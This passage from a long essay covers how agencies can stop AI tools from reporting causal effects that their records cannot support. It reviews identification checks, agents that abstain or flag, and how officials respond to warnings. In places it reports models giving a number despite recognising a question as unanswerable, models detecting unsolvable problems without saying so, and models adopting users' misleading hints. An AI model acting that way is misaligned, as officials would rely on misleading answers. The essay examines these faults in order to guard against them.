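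An instrument can narrow the range. Balazadeh, Kamkari and colleagues (2026), in *IV-ICL*, trained a network on simulated tables with an instrument and used the middle 99% of its predicted effects as the range. To test it on real outcomes, they disguised the National Supported Work trial as a study without random assignment:

1. They hid people's earlier earnings, which became the unrecorded confounder.
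2. They invented an instrument, and a treatment choice that depended on both the instrument and the hidden earnings.
3. They kept only the people whose invented choice matched the treatment they had really received.

The remaining people appear to have chosen their own treatment, but the average effect is still the same as in the trial. The network's range contained that effect every time and was on average 44% as wide as a range calculated without the instrument. Ranges from a conventional Bayesian method contained it only 25% of the time because they were far too narrow.

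The results on a trial of school class sizes are harder to interpret. With a weak instrument, the network's range was about a third as wide as the range from the known formula for the bounds (0.23 against 0.66). Both ranges contained the trial's effect. But the test did not measure whether the network's range contained every effect the data allow, so it may be narrower partly because of which worlds were simulated. Balazadeh and colleagues acknowledge that their ranges could fail if an agency's data differ too much from the simulated data.

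Javurek, Frauen and colleagues (2026), in *Amortizing Causal Sensitivity Analysis via Prior Data-Fitted Networks*, explain that unlimited data would determine the two ends of the range of effects the records allow, but how a network spreads probability between them depends entirely on the simulator. Cutting off the least likely 1% can therefore remove effects that the records allow but the simulator rarely produced. Their network instead predicts the two ends directly from the table and a user-supplied limit on how strong hidden confounding could be. Users can quickly try several limits, but someone who knows the office still has to judge which one is reasonable.

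### An audit of forecasting models

Officials can also ask forecasting models causal questions. A job office might enter its monthly job starts and adviser hours, ask for forecasts under two staffing plans, and treat the difference as the effect of the extra hours. *Forecasting Associations, Not Interventions* (Bai, 2026), a preprint from 26 October, tested four models that accept such plans. Bai fixed the test's thresholds before running any of the models.

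Each of the four models answered the same question after two simulated histories. In the first, a common cause drove both the control (here, adviser hours) and the outcome, while in the second the control varied at random. A model that estimates the effect should give the same answer both times, but none did when the common cause was hidden. One model's answers were as confounded as an ordinary regression's, and the other three models' answers were about 1.3 to 1.6 times as confounded. When the control had no effect, the models' answers still showed one after the first history, but almost none after the second.

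A regression would also be wrong when the confounder is missing, so this result alone does not show that the models waste information. Bai therefore built pairs of worlds in which the control and the outcome have the same joint distribution but the effect differs. In one such pair, put in terms of the job office, a strong local economy raises both adviser hours and job starts:

| World | Effect of one unit of adviser hours | Effect of one unit of the economy | Difference in job starts per unit of adviser hours in the data |
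|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Second | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |

Without data on the economy, no method can tell these worlds apart. Regression recovered none of the difference between the true effects. Of the two models in this test, Chronos-2 recovered at most 17% and TiRex-2 at most 6%. A model that gives both worlds the same estimate has not failed to use the data, but an official would need that estimate to be flagged. The same was true when the models had only past data on the economy.

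When Bai also supplied the economy's future path, the effect became identifiable. Regression recovered the whole difference, Chronos-2 recovered 75% of it, and TiRex-2 recovered 34%. The data were sufficient and the shortfalls came from the models, so a flag asking for more data would be wrong.

Some of the unused information is present inside the models. A simple classifier could predict whether the control had varied at random with 96% accuracy from Chronos-2's internal representation of histories that included the common cause. This resembles the finding that reasoning models detect unsolvable problems without reporting them.

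Bai then retrained Chronos-2 for a few minutes on 3,000 simulated series with a random control. This cut the difference between its two answers by about 80%, but made its ordinary forecasts 47% worse. A gentler version, which mixed in data like the model's original training data, cut the difference by 52% to 61% and made forecasts only about 1% worse on average. But when the control did nothing, it only reduced the false effect the model estimated from 0.47 to 0.41. In one test on measurements from a real wind tunnel, it still estimated only about half of the known effect.

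The audit has its own weaknesses. Bai designed the successful repairs after discovering an error in the forecasting test, and two of the four models were tested on fewer cases. But the matched pairs give trainers a useful test, because they show whether a model needs more data or needs to use its existing data better.

### What the networks have to be told

A network can detect some problems from the table alone. The range of effects it predicts should widen when there are few records, or when participants and non-participants have little in common. An analyst can also test it with a negative control. Jung and colleagues used earnings recorded before two trials of bonuses for unemployed people who found work, so the correct effect was zero. CausalFM came close to zero in both trials, but Do-PFN estimated a substantial effect in the Illinois trial. Confounding cannot explain that result because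 the bonuses were assigned at random, so an agency should run the same check on a trial before trusting a network with other records.

The network cannot determine from the table whether the office drew lots, whether the invitation letters affected work only by getting people to join the programme, or how strong an unrecorded cause might be. Someone also has to specify which columns came after the programme, whether the office deleted dropouts' files, and what "work" means in the outcome field. *A Causal Foundation Model for Structure and Outcome Prediction*, by Zhu, Mansoldo and colleagues, presents a network that accepts known parts of the causal graph and uses them to improve its predictions. Staff can supply some of the missing knowledge this way, but the network still depends on that knowledge being correct.

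It would be safer to run a network only after staff have checked the whole graph and an identification algorithm has shown whether to ask for an estimate or for bounds. Jung and colleagues' results suggest that this need not reduce accuracy, since explicit causal methods combined with TabPFN often did better than the specialised networks.

If the job office has no manual, a network trained only on worlds with recorded confounders would report an effect of about 20 points with a narrow spread. One trained on every possible mixture of claimants should report a range from −40 to +60, and the system should give the official that range.

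## From a model's flag to an official's decision

A model may recognise that a question is unanswerable and still produce a number, because most analysis software runs whatever calculation someone requests. An agency can prevent this with a system that cannot estimate an effect until the question passes an identification check. For the job programme, the system would take five steps:

1. The model restates the question: would sending every claimant on the programme, rather than none, raise the share who find work? The official confirms or corrects it.
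2. The model reads the manual, forms and field definitions. It copies out the passages that explain how the office gave out places, which files it deleted and what counts as "work". If it can't find one of these, it asks the staff.
3. The model drafts a causal graph, with a passage or a staff member's statement to justify each arrow it includes or leaves out.
4. A separate program runs the identification algorithm on the graph.
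5. If the effect is identifiable, the program unlocks the estimation tools. If the records only narrow the range of possible effects, it calculates bounds. Otherwise the system abstains. Whenever there is no single estimate, the model writes a flag.

Jung and colleagues use the same three outcomes to classify causal questions. The job office can always get bounds, because a claimant either finds work or doesn't. If the official asked about earnings instead, and earnings had no upper limit, the records might be consistent with an effect of any size.

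The second step guards against mistaking an observational study for a randomised trial. GPT-5.3 did this in 24 of the 174 questions that Sawarni and colleagues drew from real studies, and adjusted for none of the 25 background characteristics it needed. The documentation did not describe random assignment, but the question contained the word "assignment", which seems to have misled the model. Requiring it to quote a passage describing a lottery would have prevented the mistake.

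A model can get the analysis wrong even when it has the correct design. In *CausalVerify* (2026), nine models recovered the reference analysis in 15% of eligible runs, and in 51.5% when the researchers gave them the correct design. An agency should therefore use tested code for the estimation step too.

### Which agents can stop

Several published systems automate causal analysis, but they differ in what can stop them from reporting an effect. *Causal-Copilot* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that takes a table and a question, picks from more than 20 methods and writes a PDF report. If the code fails, the model changes the method or its settings until the code runs. Users can intervene along the way, but the job office's table would cause no errors, so these error checks would not stop the agent from reporting a 20-point effect.

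An early version of DoWhy, a software library from the open-source project PyWhy, warned users about unrecorded common causes and prompted them to confirm that they wanted to ignore these and continue. One setting skipped the prompt, and PyWhy's official example *Sensitivity analysis for non-parametric causal estimators* turns it on. This is reasonable in an example about measuring the influence of hidden confounding, but an analyst who copies the line into other work won't see the prompt.

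Netflix's oci-agent, the subject of *A Human-Augmenting Agentic Workflow for Observational Causal Inference*, has a critic that can withhold certification from an estimate. It checks whether the two groups being compared have similar recorded characteristics and whether people of each kind had between a 10% and 90% chance of being in either group. On 231 simulated datasets, the critic rejected 39 estimates, which were clearly less accurate than the 192 it accepted. On LaLonde's job-training data, it withheld certification in all but one of the runs that used the less comparable survey group. The system still produced an estimate each time, with a median error of 52%.

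These checks can't detect a cause that nobody recorded. Suppose the job office's files contain only age and sex, and half the claimants of every age and sex joined. The groups would match perfectly and everyone would have had a 50% chance of joining, so the estimate of 20 points would pass both checks even in world B, where the programme did nothing. The Netflix team states that the method assumes no hidden confounding.

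*Facilitating the Adoption of Causal Inference Methods Through LLM-Empowered Co-Pilot* (Berrevoets, Piskorz and colleagues, 2025) presents an agent called CATE-B that can stop before it estimates anything. The agent infers part of a causal graph from the data, then uses a language model to search the scientific literature and decide the direction of the remaining arrows, with a confidence score for each. It then looks for a set of columns that would remove the confounding, and returns "Failure" if there is none. If several sets would work, it picks the one that depends least on doubtful arrows, such as a set that relies on an arrow with 90% confidence over one that relies on an arrow with 60%.

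CATE-B checks whether an arrow might point the other way, but this doesn't help if the graph omits motivation. It would then find nothing to adjust for and report the 20-point gap. The literature is also unlikely to describe how one office gave out places. *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support* (2025) argues that causal links suggested by a language model should never enter the analysis as prior knowledge, even as a soft preference. That is too strict if staff review each link, but the argument is a good reason to ask them whether the model's arrows are right.

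The closest existing design to the five steps is in Rovai (2026), in *CIVeX*, which checks the actions of software agents rather than policy analyses. Before an agent changes a database, for instance, CIVeX tests whether the effect of the change is identifiable from past records. It then returns one of four verdicts:

- Execute, if the effect is identifiable and the lower end of its confidence interval is high enough.
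- Reject, if the effect is identifiable but too small or too costly.
- Experiment, if the effect is not identifiable but a trial would be cheap and reversible.
- Abstain, if the effect is not identifiable and a trial would be too risky.

In 1,890 simulated tasks, CIVeX never approved a harmful action. It scored 2.23 under the strongest confounding, compared with 0.99 for a system that always abstained and 2.76 for one given the true effects. Claude Opus, given the same graph and told to reason step by step, achieved 74% of CIVeX's score. But the graph in these tests correctly showed where the hidden causes were, and Rovai stresses that the safety guarantee depends on this.

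| System | What it checks | What happens if the check fails |
|---|---|---|
| Causal-Copilot | Whether the code runs | It revises the analysis and tries again |
| DoWhy (early version) | Whether the graph has unrecorded common causes | It asks the user, unless a setting skips the question |
| oci-agent | Whether the groups are comparable on recorded columns | It gives a number but withholds certification |
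| CATE-B | Whether adjusting for some set of columns would work | It returns "Failure" |
| CIVeX | Whether the effect is identifiable from the graph | It proposes an experiment or abstains |

### Checking that the verdict follows from the reasoning

A model can also reason correctly and then give a verdict that contradicts its reasoning. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* tests a remedy called Recursive Causal Audit, in which a second model judges the first model's reply. The judge has no answer key, so it checks only whether the reply is complete and consistent, whether the verdict follows from the reasoning, and whether the first model has simply adopted the user's opinion.

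If a reply fails, the model has to try again. The system uses a new prompt to instruct it to be highly sceptical, ignore the user's hints, and provide the variables, a sketch of the causal graph and the main assumptions. After three failures, the model must also state what further evidence would change its verdict. If all five retries fail, the system returns the attempt the judge criticised least.

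There is little evidence that the audit improves causal judgement. Before the audit, GPT-5.2 answered "conditional", meaning that the answer depended on missing facts, 92% of the time on 100 counterfactual cases. The audit lowered this rate, but the paper shows the change only in a chart and doesn't test which part of the method caused it. It is also unclear whether the change is an improvement, because the paper treats similar cases differently. In one example, Alice presses a button and a light comes on, and the answer key gives "conditional" for whether the light would have stayed off otherwise. In another, Bob presses a button and a machine beeps, and the paper criticises GPT-5.2 for answering "conditional".

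On mathematics problems with misleading hints, GPT-5.1 adopted the wrong hint in 8% to 11% of cases under four other methods and in none under the audit. Under the audit, however, it also rejected 12% of correct hints. An agency should not copy the instruction to ignore all hints, because an official who mentions that the office drew lots is also giving the model a hint. The judge would also pass an answer that is consistent but wrong, such as a graph that omits motivation followed by an estimate of 20 points. The audit can therefore supplement the identification check but not replace it.

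### What a useful flag contains

An official who receives a flag needs to know what to do next. The flag should therefore contain the question, the threat, the field or process that creates the threat, the missing information, what the records can still show, and the cheapest data that would settle the matter. If the job office has no manual, the model might write:

"You asked whether sending every claimant on the job programme would raise the share who find work. I can't tell from these 2,000 files.

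"Of the people who took part, 60% found work, compared with 40% of those who didn't take part. The 'joined' field records who took part but not how they got their places. If keener claimants volunteered, they might have been more likely to find work anyway."

The files do rule out some answers. If they are complete and record work correctly, the programme's effect on employment is between a fall of 40 percentage points and a rise of 60. If the people who joined were also at least as employable as the rest, the programme raised employment by at most 20 points.

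"The easiest next step is to find the instructions that advisers followed when they gave out places. If they drew lots, I can estimate the effect at about 20 points, give or take 4. If they didn't, I would need a good record of each claimant's job prospects before the programme. If you have neither, you could draw lots for places in the next intake. With 400 applicants and 200 places, you would know the effect on that intake to within about 10 points.

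"Until then, please don't report the 20-point gap as the programme's effect."

A stock caveat would be much shorter: "Correlation does not imply causation, and unmeasured factors may have influenced these results. Please interpret them with caution." The official could not act on this, because it doesn't identify a document to find or a person to ask.

The flag could also include a reminder to the official that more files would not narrow the range. In the simulated job-training programme in Carlos Mendez's *Introduction to Partial Identification*, the bounds stayed just as wide when the sample grew from 100 people to 5,000.

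The algorithm by Väänänen and colleagues can list measurements that would make an effect identifiable, but someone has to add how much work each would take. Finding a manual might take an hour, matching the files to old employment records two weeks, and a new lottery six months. Sometimes no single measurement is enough. Suppose the programme helps people through a certificate and a job fair. Motivation affects who joins and who earns the certificate, while living nearby affects who joins and who attends the fair. If the office recorded neither motivation nor address, the flag must list more than one measurement, or the official will spend time on one that doesn't settle the question.

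### How people respond to warnings and advice

A good flag can still fail if officials ignore it. In *Bias in the Loop*, Ugale (2026) argues that fraud examiners tend to rely too much on risk scores and to look for familiar patterns, and that agencies should design their systems to account for these tendencies. The evidence from experiments and real cases is more mixed.

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, one with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert. In one of the experiments with members of the public, people followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about the person concerned. The civil servants did not show this pattern, perhaps because the recent childcare benefits scandal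 had made them more alert to such stereotyping.

Officials can also notice errors if they have other information. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a period when a technical fault gave Allegheny County's hotline screeners some wrong risk scores. The screeners, who could see the family's history and had heard the allegation, were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones. An official who asks about the job programme may have only the model's summary, and a figure of 20 points would not look wrong.

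The wording of a warning affects how people respond to it. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions with help from an AI system. When the system expressed doubt in the first person, people agreed with it less often and gave more accurate answers. An impersonal phrase such as "it's not clear" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. This supports starting a flag with "I can't tell from these files".

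Numerical uncertainty is easier to overlook. *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023) found that policymakers gave too little weight to the width of confidence intervals and responded more strongly to good news than to bad. Such an official might see "20 points, with a possible range from −40 to +60" and remember the 20. If the effect is not identifiable, the flag should therefore give the range without a central figure.

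Agencies may worry that admitting uncertainty will reduce public trust in them. Van der Bles and colleagues (2020) tested whether it does in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, partly through a news story on the BBC website. A numerical range lowered trust only slightly, while a vague verbal statement of uncertainty lowered it more.

None of these experiments tested a flag that withholds a causal estimate. An agency could test one by randomly giving officials one of three replies about the same programme: the 20-point figure alone, the figure with a stock caveat, or the full flag. It could then record who approves more funding and who asks for the manual. Some officials should receive a version in which the office drew lots to choose participants, to check whether flags in other cases have made them distrust sound estimates.

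### Pressure for a number

An official with a deadline may respond to a flag by asking again. If a model flags an unanswerable question 70% of the time, and each attempt is independent, the chance of getting at least one number in five attempts is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. The official may not intend to cheat, since people naturally reword a question after an unhelpful reply. A log that contains only the final answer would omit any earlier flags.

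The system should therefore save every attempt, along with the graph, the passages behind it and the name of anyone who overrides a flag. It could follow the example of CIVeX, whose certificates record the graph, the assumptions, the argument for identifiability, the estimate and a digital fingerprint of the data, so that an auditor can repeat the decision later. *Evidence-Grounded Auditing of Identification Assumptions in Climate-Policy Causal Evaluations* (2026) describes ARGUS, a system that retrieves and assesses evidence in a fixed order and uses a language model only within those two stages. The model has less freedom than an agent that plans its own work, but a reviewer can trace each judgement to the evidence.

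A log helps only if someone outside the project reads it. An agency could require any submission that cites a causal estimate to attach the original flag or certificate, which would make omissions like the one in the Robodebt proposal harder.

### Transparency and evaluation rules

In 2021, British ministers introduced the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a public form for describing government algorithms. The government made it mandatory for departments in 2024, but through guidance rather than law. According to Trendall, 125 records had been published by April 2026, all but nine of them from 2025 or later.

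DWP withheld 17 fields in its record of the Universal Credit advances model, including how it collected and cleaned the data and whether the data are complete and representative. It cited the crime-prevention exemption in freedom of information law. Anyone refused information under that law can complain to a regulator, but the transparency standard offers no such route. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a legal charity, told Trendall that departments may be "marking their own homework".

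DWP has a reasonable case for hiding the features that make a request look suspicious. But a fraudster probably couldn't exploit knowing whether the training data included random checks, and an analyst needs that fact to judge the model. DWP could publish it, or let an independent auditor see the full record. DWP also used the form's "benefits" field to credit the model with helping to halve fraud, but the form has no field for what would have happened without the model.

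Official evaluation guidance comes closer to addressing whether the data can support a causal answer. The UK Treasury's Magenta Book advises departments to plan an evaluation while designing a policy, when they can still arrange a lottery or a staggered start. The Treasury's Aqua Book, on the quality of government analysis, advises analysts to explain uncertainty to the people who commission their work. In the United States, a 2018 law on evidence-based policymaking requires large federal agencies to appoint evaluation officers and publish evaluation plans. An agency could add the identification check to these procedures.

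The European Union's AI Act sets stricter rules for "high-risk" systems, including many that help decide who gets public benefits. Developers must examine where their training data came from, what the data are supposed to measure and what gaps they have. Human overseers must be able to understand a system's limits and guard against relying on it too much. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, to December 2027 at the latest for systems of this kind. The rules mainly concern decisions about individuals, so they would probably not cover an official who asks a chatbot whether a job programme worked.

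US federal rules have a similar gap. A White House budget office memorandum of April 2025 gave agencies a year to introduce safeguards for "high-impact" AI, such as testing before use, impact assessments that consider data quality, and human oversight. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people. An evaluation that leads an agency to close a programme could affect thousands of people without clearly meeting that definition. The memorandum also does not bind counties such as Allegheny.

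### When a flag becomes an excuse

An official who would rather not know whether a policy discriminates may welcome a flag that the data cannot answer the question. Amnesty International similarly accuses DWP, whose systems it calls untestable, of "claiming this limitation absolves them" of their duty to treat people equally. An agency that chooses what to record can also avoid scrutiny by not collecting the data needed to test its policies.

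But forcing a model to answer can also hide discrimination. In the police stops example, a model forced to answer would probably have cleared the officers, because the file made them look less violent towards Black civilians. That false answer would have ended the inquiry, while a flag would at least have given officials a reason to count encounters. Officials may ignore a flag, but a false answer is more dangerous because they can cite it as evidence.

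A flag is easier to misuse if it contains only a warning that the data cannot support a causal answer. It should also include any disparity the records show and a statement that a lack of proof is not evidence of fair treatment. The agency should then name someone to obtain the missing data by a fixed date. Suppose a referral rule needlessly delays payments to 1,000 people a month. If a flag about it goes unanswered for a year, the rule will have delayed payments to 12,000 people.

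The agency can often act before it has the data. DWP can shorten the delay for non-UK nationals whose requests staff go on to approve, even if it does not know why its model refers so many of them. A job office with more applicants than places can draw lots for the next intake, which treats applicants equally and produces the evidence missing from the old files.
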